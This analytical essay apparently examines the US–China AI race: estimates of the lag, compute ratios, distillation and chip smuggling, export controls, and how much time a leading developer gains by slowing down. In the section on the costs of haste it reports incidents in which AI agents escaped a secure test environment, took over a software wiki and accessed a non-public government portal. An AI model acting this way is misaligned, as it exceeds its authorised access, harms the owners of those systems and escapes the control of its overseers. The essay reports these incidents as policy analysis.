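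Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race, although racing comes out ahead in their final table. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing can persuade a rival to start, so the belief that a race is inevitable helps to cause one. In a follow-up from October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump as declaring that whoever wins AI wins, which gives Chinese leaders some reason to doubt that the United States would hold back.

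### The least cautious developer decides

Even developers with no wish to beat one another could go too fast. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one member can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, a problem the paper terms the unilateralist's curse.

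Competition pushes developers to cut safety because the most optimistic developer decides for the whole group. Suppose a new system is too dangerous to build, and each developer has a 90% chance of recognising this. A single developer would wrongly go ahead 10% of the time. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless, and less enmity between them wouldn't prevent it. For a cautious programme, the rival's date in the time budget is therefore the earliest date among all its rivals, and an additional rival can make that date earlier but not later.

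Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone when others in their position disagree. A majority vote is one simple way to apply it. If the five developers went ahead only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41% to about 1%. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. This makes the curse weaker than in the example but also makes the vote less useful, because a majority may share the same mistake.

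## How far behind the followers are and how they catch up

How cautious a leader can be without being overtaken depends on how far behind its nearest rival is. Estimates made in 2026 of the gap between the United States and China ranged from a few weeks to a year. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### The lead in months

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Chinese models were only months behind American ones, according to investingLive's *China just months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO says* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap at 3 to 12 months in a report translated in 虎嗅's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). In July, after the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows,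 what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. In October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

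The true lead is unlikely to have changed from weeks to nine months so quickly. The July figure makes sense if it counts the days between releases. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and K3's benchmark scores looked level with those of the leading American models. The blogger scaling01 lists these dates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but doubts that K3 had really caught up.

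The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, gives a steadier picture. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank that Bajraktari heads, uses Epoch's chart to estimate the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points in November 2025. In mid-2026, Fable 5 scored 163 on the index and Kimi K3 scored 158.

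These points convert roughly into months. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or 15 points a year, so 5 points is about four months of progress. K3 also came out five weeks after Fable 5, so its total lag is about five months. At the same pace, the gap was a little over two months in January 2025 and seven months that November. If these conversions are roughly right, China's lag has gone up and down since early 2025, with no clear trend.

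The gap can look very different on tests of a single skill. In July the American government's testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, measured how well K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

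The gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between the countries, partly because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap was broadly the same in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well at attacking three simulated networks as a model Anthropic had released in June. That is a lag of four months, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot released the weights.

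American companies also overtake one another. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist still updates, compares their scores on Epoch's index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores sped up in the same way in late 2025, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a year or so apart. METR, by contrast, attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI doing research. If nostalgebraist is right, a frontier company with plenty of chips needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that its competitor had already shown to work.

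### Why the measures disagree

Benchmarks may understate how far behind the followers are. Stanford's 2026 AI Index judged the performance gap effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* But the blogger gleech suspects that Chinese models generalise less well to tasks they haven't seen, and cites one whose score fell on fresh questions. A company that is behind has good reason to tune its models for widely watched tests. Such tuning would help explain why K3 is 5 points behind on a broad index but scores less than half as much as American models at writing attacks.

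Unreleased models make all these measures less accurate. If the leader finishes a model *x* months before releasing it and the follower holds its own back for *y* months, the true lag is the lag between releases plus *x* − *y*. For example, if the leader holds its model back for three months and the follower releases immediately, a public lag of five months means a true lag of eight. Anthropic's *x* can be large. On 4 December 2026 it published scores for three internal models, from August, September and November, none of which it had released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

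Chinese companies could also be hiding strong models, and Anthropic thinks they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary. But a follower that wants customers and investors to believe it has caught up has less reason than the leader to delay releasing its best model, so public comparisons probably understate the lead.

### The compute ratio

Many analysts prefer to compare compute, which is harder to game than a benchmark, but their ratios also differ. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and remote access push its effective share closer to 40%. In the table, this is interpreted as 40% of Nvidia's output.

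| What is compared | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project |
| Total compute, 2026 | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Total compute if America tightens its controls | 11 to 1 | A study cited by Anthropic |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output and the chips China can use | 2.5 to 1 | Sullivan |

The 25 to 1 ratio compares what two companies make, so it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese developers use. The 2.5 to 1 ratio includes those chips, but it is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gap in total compute unless Sullivan meant something narrower. Nine to one is a reasonable middle figure, but the true ratio could easily be half that.

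National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips among developers. The AI Futures Project put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek at barely 1%. If China pooled two thirds of its chips in one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, while the forecasters expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20%. That company would have at most twice the compute of China's project, even though the United States as a whole would have five times as much as China. This is why the forecasters expected China to stay only 3 to 6 months behind through 2028.

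### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) proposes judging any method of catching up by whether it helps companies with little compute more than companies with a lot. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Published research does little to help followers catch up, though they can copy quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek used a tenth of the compute. But the leaders read the same papers, and even a follower that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax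 and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with borrowed ideas they have to find out what works.

Some shared ideas even favour the leader. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that raises the efficiency of a small training run by a factor of 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4. When a method like that becomes public, the company with the most chips gains the most.

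Staff carry methods between companies in both directions. The AI Futures Project describes companies luring away a competitor's top researchers with higher salaries and debriefing them for technical secrets. The richest companies win most of these contests. Epoch finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The minority who return home help China out of proportion to their number, because one person can carry a method that took thousands of experiments to find.

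Distillation helps the poorer company more, since a leader learns little from copying a weaker model. A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 32 billion parameters (the trained numbers that make up a model) scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Epoch AI concludes, from admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Followers still have to do much of the reinforcement learning themselves.

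Open models also help latecomers more than leaders, though leaders benefit too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

Smuggled and rented chips most clearly meet Epoch's test, because they narrow the compute gap itself. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic, which collects these cases, has an interest in tighter controls, but if Sullivan's 40% is roughly right, most of the advanced compute China uses comes from smuggling and renting.

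There is less evidence about how much theft helps followers catch up than there is for the other channels. A follower that stole a model's weights could erase the leader's advantage from that model overnight. It would still have fewer chips to run copies on, and it wouldn't automatically learn how to train the next model. Stolen training methods help less at first, but they help for longer because the thief can keep building on them.

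The last channel is falling costs, which help followers even without contact with the leader. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If costs fall *r*-fold a year, a follower with *g* times less compute can match the leader's current capability after ln *g* / ln *r* years. With *r* at 13, that is about ten months for a ninefold gap, seven and a half for a fivefold gap and four for a gap of 2.5. The estimate covers the price of using models, and training costs may fall more slowly. Still, ten months is longer than most estimates of China's lag, which suggests either that the compute gap between the top projects is well below ninefold or that the other channels shorten the lag by several months.

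### Homegrown and derived capability

The current lag is a poor guide to what a rival could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, the use of American models as research assistants, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning that Chinese companies buy. They argue that this split determines how many months a slowdown would gain.

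They single out distillation as plausibly important and relatively easy to fix. Of the kinds of help they list, distillation and AI research assistance improve only as American models do, so both would level off if the leaders stopped releasing stronger models. But smuggled chips, which are also on the list, would keep arriving and improving for as long as Nvidia designs new ones.

Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from copying and how much from their own work. The figures for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, show how hard that would be. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. SCSP lists at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These are one company's allegations and cover different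 periods. But Moonshot made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026, although its alleged total was only about an eighth of Alibaba's. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own and that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of copying.

### Larger in ideas, smaller in months

A leader's advantage in know-how can grow while its lead in time shrinks, because followers close the same gap sooner when everybody moves faster. Suppose the leader's private know-how is worth 6 points of capability, and both sides gain 1 point a month from methods they share. The lead is six months. If better shared methods then triple everyone's pace, while the leader's private know-how grows to 9 points, the lead falls to three months. Most progress in AI seems to have been shared in this way. The AI Futures Project thinks the big companies in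 both countries are all within a year or so of one another because secrets leak.

If the speedup stays private, so that only the leader accelerates, the usual measure of the lead badly understates how far behind the follower is. If the gap again starts at 6 points, but the leader advances by 3 points a month while the follower stays at 1, the gap after a year is 30 points. The follower is then where the leader was ten months earlier, so the lead by the usual measure is ten months. But at its own pace, the follower would need 30 months to reach the leader's current level.

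AI research assistants could produce this kind of private speedup, because a frontier company can run its best unreleased models on its own research. Epoch thinks that could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stays fixed. Anthropic also gave this as its reason for redacting so much of METR's assessment. Once the methods leak, other developers get the same speedup and the lead in months shrinks again.

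### How well chip controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. By some estimates at the time, the American lead was three years or more, and it has since shrunk to months. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because some chips got past them from the start and nobody knows how close China would be if it had been able to buy freely.

Chinese executives mostly believe that the controls hurt. Several have called the chip shortage their main constraint, and Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has suggested that the gap with America may be widening. China is further behind in making chips than in building models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, because China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and can't make enough high-speed memory.

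The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Chinese companies also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these two factors make a gap of about 6.4 to 1 in the compute bought, and most of it comes from the difference in spending. The controls may be responsible for some of that difference too, since they prevent Chinese companies from buying some chips.

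Enforcement could clearly improve. American export law covers selling chips but not renting them out remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that loophole by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The agency that enforces the controls had a budget of about $200 million when the AI Futures Project examined it, and CNAS had recommended spending another $57 million on enforcement. If the United States and its allies closed off smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation, Anthropic thinks they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic doesn't show how it got that figure, and it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so 24 months looks optimistic.

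Chip controls also become less effective over time. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if America and its allies also strictly control chipmaking equipment and components. That is late enough for the controls to help preserve the lead if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but today's controls will have done little for the lead if it arrives in 2045.

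### Limits on distillation, and security

Companies have had little success in keeping distillers out. Relay services called transfer stations pass requests on to American models and hide their origin. SCSP counts about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's disclosures. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. Followers seem to turn to another route when one is restricted.

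Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic would have had to stop 96% of that to get it down to 4 billion. (A stronger model may take more data to copy, which would make partial blocking more useful.)

Keeping the best models away from the public would work better, and Epoch gives this as one reason to doubt that distillers can keep up. But it would cost the leader revenue, and the company would need to be sure it could trust the customers it did let in. Restricting chips may also help, because a distiller still needs compute to train on the outputs it has collected.

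Security against a state is the hardest to judge, since a successful theft may never become public. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security greatly, but doubts that either can stop methods from leaking by 2028. Its main reason is that strict security also slows the leader. If a company moved its researchers to a military base and banned their phones, many would quit. Some protections burden researchers less, such as making it physically slow to copy a model out of a data centre, but these protect the weights and don't stop researchers from taking ideas with them when they change jobs.

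### Algorithms against chips

The case for relying on chips became more complicated on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 25 times Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, a model that was already nearly two years old.

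Capability can rise without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's data on three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's composite index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so this isn't quite the same as progress without compute.

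In May, while arguing for tighter chip controls, Anthropic had written that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. Kaplan was describing recent years, so both statements can be true, but they lead to very different views of how much chip controls can do. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, a country with a ninth of America's compute can probably train one once it knows the methods.

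Rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size have the same weakness. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN worries that it may already be too late for agreements based on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had said only that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so the largest could have used more.

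Chips still matter for discovering new methods, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is research compute. In this model, a rival that had the same labour as the leader but a ninth of the compute, and did not copy, would progress at 37% of the leader's pace. It would need six times the leader's research labour to keep up.

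The same formula suggests that talent deserves more weight than the AI Futures Project gives it. The group supposes that China might one day have two to four times as much research talent as America, and says this would matter very little next to the compute gap. By Greenblatt's exponents, four times the labour would fully offset a fivefold compute deficit, and would bring a rival with a ninefold deficit up to about 80% of the leader's pace. The exponents are rough guesses, and the group doubts that China has any such advantage in talent. But AI systems can also do research, so a rival that stole or downloaded a strong model could gain labour much faster than it could by training people.

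## How much time a leader gains by slowing alone

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Sullivan's estimate of that lead in The Harvard Crimson would let the United States slow down by about six months at most, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested using only part of a lead, with a country two years ahead perhaps spending six months of it on safety.

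Anthropic hasn't offered to slow down alone. The second step of Amodei's plan would limit the rate of progress, and that step needs the whole industry to take part.

The limit is exact only if the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that relies partly on copying the leader will slow down when the leader does, so a leader who is six months ahead can gain more than six months by slowing.

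### The sum behind the limit

The numbers here are illustrative, except for the six-month lead. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress per month at full speed, then slows to a fraction *s* of that speed. The rival is *L* months of progress behind and has so far kept pace. A share *h* of the rival's progress comes from its own work and continues whatever the leader does. The rest comes from the leader's work and rises or falls with the leader's pace.

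The rival then moves at *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*. This exceeds the leader's speed, *s*, by *h*(1 − *s*), so the gap shrinks by that amount each month and the rival draws level after *L*/(*h*(1 − *s*)) months. Each month, the leader falls 1 − *s* further behind where it would have been had it sprinted, so its total delay is *L*/*h* when the rival draws level.

| Homegrown share *h* | Leader's speed *s* | Rival draws level after | Delay gained over a sprint |
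|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 0 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 30 months | 15 months |

Amodei's limit is the case where *h* is 1. If *h* is 0.4, the same lead gains 15 months, within the year or two he hopes for. The leader's speed doesn't change the delay, only how long the leader takes to use it up. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the lead at six to nine months. A nine-month lead would gain 9 months if *h* is 1 and 22.5 months if *h* is 0.4.

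The formula also shows why most existing safety rules barely affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that bills such as California's SB 53, which require companies to test for dangerous abilities and publish safety policies, add 1–2% to the cost of training. Even if that made the leader 2% slower, a rival that copied nothing from the leader would need 25 years to close a six-month gap.

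### How much of the rival's progress is its own

There are good reasons to think *h* is below 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a newsletter essay, applies the same argument to open models from the rest of the world. It also suggests companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect the lead but gain little time for safety, since the internal models are the first that could be dangerous.

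Nobody has measured *h*, so 0.4 could be far off. Smuggled chips also count towards the homegrown share here, because they speed up the rival whatever pace the leader chooses.

The formula probably overstates the leader's gain as well, because a rival can keep copying work the leader has already done. When copying takes time, a gentle slowdown gains more time than a full stop. Suppose that copied progress follows the leader's pace with a lag of six months. If the leader stops completely, the rival continues at full speed on old material and catches up after six months, so Amodei's limit is right again even though *h* is 0.4. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the rival catches up after 21 months and the delay is 10.5 months.

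If a rival steals the leader's best model and the methods behind it, *L* falls to almost nothing, and so does *L*/0.4.

Besides preventing that disaster, better security slows the rival. If the rival can copy only a fraction *c* of what it copied before, its speed falls to *h* + *c*(1 − *h*)*s*. With *h* at 0.4 and the leader at half speed, blocking half of the copying extends the time until the rival draws level from 30 months to 120. If the leader blocks all of it, the rival's speed is 0.4 to the leader's 0.5, so it never catches up. These results are very sensitive to the invented numbers, and with *h* at 0.6 the rival would catch up even if it copied nothing. But they suggest that a leader planning to slow down should work on security first.

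### A lead in chips

Parrack, whose article for the research group Forethought appeared in October 2026, prefers to measure a lead in compute rather than months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a smaller advantage than the ninefold one at the national level. Extra compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. Because research doesn't parallelise perfectly, Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' AI is equally capable.

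The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. Greenblatt's rough model of research, in which labour counts for slightly more than compute, gives 1.76 if the two companies have equal staff. If AI systems did all the research and ran on the same chips, labour would grow with compute and the advantage could approach the full 3.5. So 1.9 seems a reasonable guess while human researchers still matter.

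By the square-root rule, the American company could match the Chinese company's research speed with 29% of the compute it would use in a sprint. With 57%, twice what the Chinese company uses, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack proposes something like this, with the remaining compute going to safety and security. On these numbers, the leader could stay at this slower pace indefinitely and still pull further ahead.

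This is hard to reconcile with the record. If Chinese companies progressed at 1/1.9 of the American pace, their lag should grow by more than five months a year, yet it has shown no clear trend since early 2025. The compute advantage may be worth less than Parrack thinks, or it may only now be starting to matter as AI takes over more of the research. Copying could also explain the lack of a trend. If the rival keeps pace today by adding copied progress to its own slower research, then *h* is 1/1.87, or about 0.53. A leader that used twice its rival's compute would then lose a six-month lead after almost four years, and one that matched its rival's compute would lose it after two years.

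Even four years of slower progress would be valuable, but in this example it amounts to only 11 months of delay compared with a sprint. To slow down indefinitely, the leader would have to stop most of the copying.

### Seventeen times the deployment

Parrack also proposes a second use for the compute that doesn't require faster research. If the United States and China had equally good AI, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, in the economy or in the armed forces. That would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

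Parrack calls America's ninefold lead in compute something of a floor, because China would have to take chips away from deployment to compete in research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If China uses half of its compute for research and development, it has 0.5 left to deploy. If an American company matches that research, America has 8.5 left to deploy, which is 17 times as much as China.

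This calculation counts only one American company. If three companies each matched the Chinese total, America would have 7.5 left and the ratio would be 15. If America has seven times China's compute, as Freedom Frequency estimates, and only one company matches the Chinese total, the ratio is 13. The ratio rises mainly because China has given up half of its deployment. A ratio of 17 does not mean the American workforce has grown, because America deploys slightly less than before in every version of the calculation.

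The idea that total compute matters more than the best model appeared earlier in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which points out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore build comparable models but still be unable to serve as many users, try as many approaches or support as many companies.

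Numbers can't make up for every difference in quality, though. Nine good programmers may lose to one hacker who knows of a flaw they don't. If the rival's AI became much more capable, it might find attacks that no number of weaker defenders would notice. The argument from deployment is strongest while the two sides' AIs are similarly capable, which is the case Parrack has in mind.

### Ways the compute argument could fail

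Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't. This would seriously weaken the argument, because the 3.5-fold advantage is between individual companies. The AI Futures Project's earlier figures imply that the leading American company would have at most twice the compute of a pooled Chinese project. With twice the compute, its research would be 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule, so it could slow to 71% of its full speed before falling below the Chinese project's pace, compared with 53% in Parrack's case. Pooling would take time and be hard to hide from the Chinese companies' customers, so the leader would probably have some warning.

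Export controls might fail during the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. These ratios cover only new chips, so they would take a few years to change each country's total. But if America's total fell from nine times China's to twice China's, and companies' shares of those totals stayed the same, the leading American company would go from having 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart to about 0.8 times as much. It would then have no compute advantage to draw on while slowing down.

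China is unlikely to reach that point soon with its own chips, since the AI Futures Project expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. So the danger in the next few years comes mostly from American decisions about chip sales and enforcement. Astral Codex Ten notes that, oddly, some of the people who most fear that safety rules will lose America the race also support selling China the chips.

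The leader might also lose its lead by accident, if it misjudges how far ahead it is or a rival has a breakthrough. With a 1.9-fold advantage in research speed, a leader that had fallen three months behind could catch up in a little over six months by returning to full speed. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies only if both developers have equally capable AI. A rival that is ahead has better AI researchers, and if they make its research 1.9 times as fast, they cancel the leader's advantage in chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes an effect of that size quite plausible.

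A leader should therefore keep some of its lead in reserve. Amodei's older suggestion was to use six months of a two-year lead, which would have left three quarters of it. Using a quarter of a six-month lead would allow only six weeks.

Another objection is that methods matter more than chips. Kaplan's disclosures about Claude, five weeks after Parrack's article, strengthened it. The objection only partly weakens the compute argument, because finding methods takes experiments and experiments take chips. How much the extra chips add to the lead depends on whether the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. As long as most advances quickly spread to the other country or are stolen, as Astral Codex Ten observes, research on American chips produces methods for both sides, and the extra research speed adds little to the lead.

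### What haste costs

Parrack also argues that a sprint is slower than it looks. The evidence is that setbacks delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, and within days it scrapped the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Over the summer, its agents had also taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board and gained access to a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

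A company can slow down without losing progress overall only if the slowdown is mild. Suppose a sprinting company loses two months a year to setbacks, and a steadier pace would prevent them all. The company could then run at 83% of full speed and make as much progress as before. At half speed, it would make four months less progress each year than it would by sprinting, even with the setbacks.

Avoiding setbacks through caution saves a country less time than it saves a company. While OpenAI was dealing with its agents, Anthropic and Google kept going, and a country's lead depends on whichever of its companies is in front. But a hurried rival can suffer the same setbacks, which would give a careful leader some extra time.

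### What a cap on compute does to progress

A government or company that wants to run at half speed needs to know what to limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of the software tasks that AI can complete depends on compute. In the model, this length, called the time horizon, is a function of *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* measures how efficiently the algorithms use it. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the compute spent on experiments, β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help.

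Compute therefore contributes both to training and to the search for better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in compute. The predicted straight-line relationship fitted fairly well, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delays AI that can do a month-long task half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can do it 80% of the time by seven years.

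A single cut in compute isn't enough to keep a company at half speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable. If its total compute quadruples every year, capping that share at 15% sets the company back by about a year, after which its research compute grows as fast as before. At half speed, research compute would only double each year, so the cap would have to halve each year.

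Larsen and Dean also estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. The match with the simple sum may be a coincidence. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research, which rules out an explosion driven by AI labour alone. If AI researchers can make rapid progress with few experiments, a cap on compute will slow the leader less than they predict.

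### Spending the lead early or late

If a leader uses a month of its lead to slow down early, it can't use that month later. *Slowing AI* argues that time is generally worth more late in development, when more powerful models can help with safety research and it is clearer what the dangerous models will look like.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if a global pause proves impossible, a company that cares about alignment should stay ahead, stop at the last possible moment and use nearly superintelligent AI for alignment research. He admits that this is dangerous. He rejects the view that such a company must stop now, whatever its rivals do, and try to raise awareness.

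Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop for a limited time, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. With the values used earlier, a three-month trial would shorten the lead by between 1.2 and 3 months. That is a lot for a developer with a six-month lead, but the trial might be worthwhile if it offered a fair chance that others would join. Irving concedes that the decision to resume would rest on ambiguous evidence, which companies aren't used to acting on.

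A leader should save its lead for later only if the lead is likely enough to last. Suppose a month of safety work near the end of development is worth three months of it now. If the lead has a 50% chance of lasting that long, the leader should save it, but if the chance is 25%, the leader should use it now. Theft, leaks and faster progress all lower that chance.

To stop at the last moment, the leader must also know to within a month or two when its own models and its rival's will reach the dangerous level. A complete stop gains the least time of any slowdown if the rival still has a backlog of the leader's work to copy. A leader might do better to secure its work now, save most of its lead, and slow down in stages as its models approach the dangerous level.

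### What being overtaken would cost

How much of its lead a country should risk depends on what would happen if it lost that lead. In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, America keeps its advantage in compute and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese companies catch up, which Anthropic expects to result in authoritarian leadership in AI.

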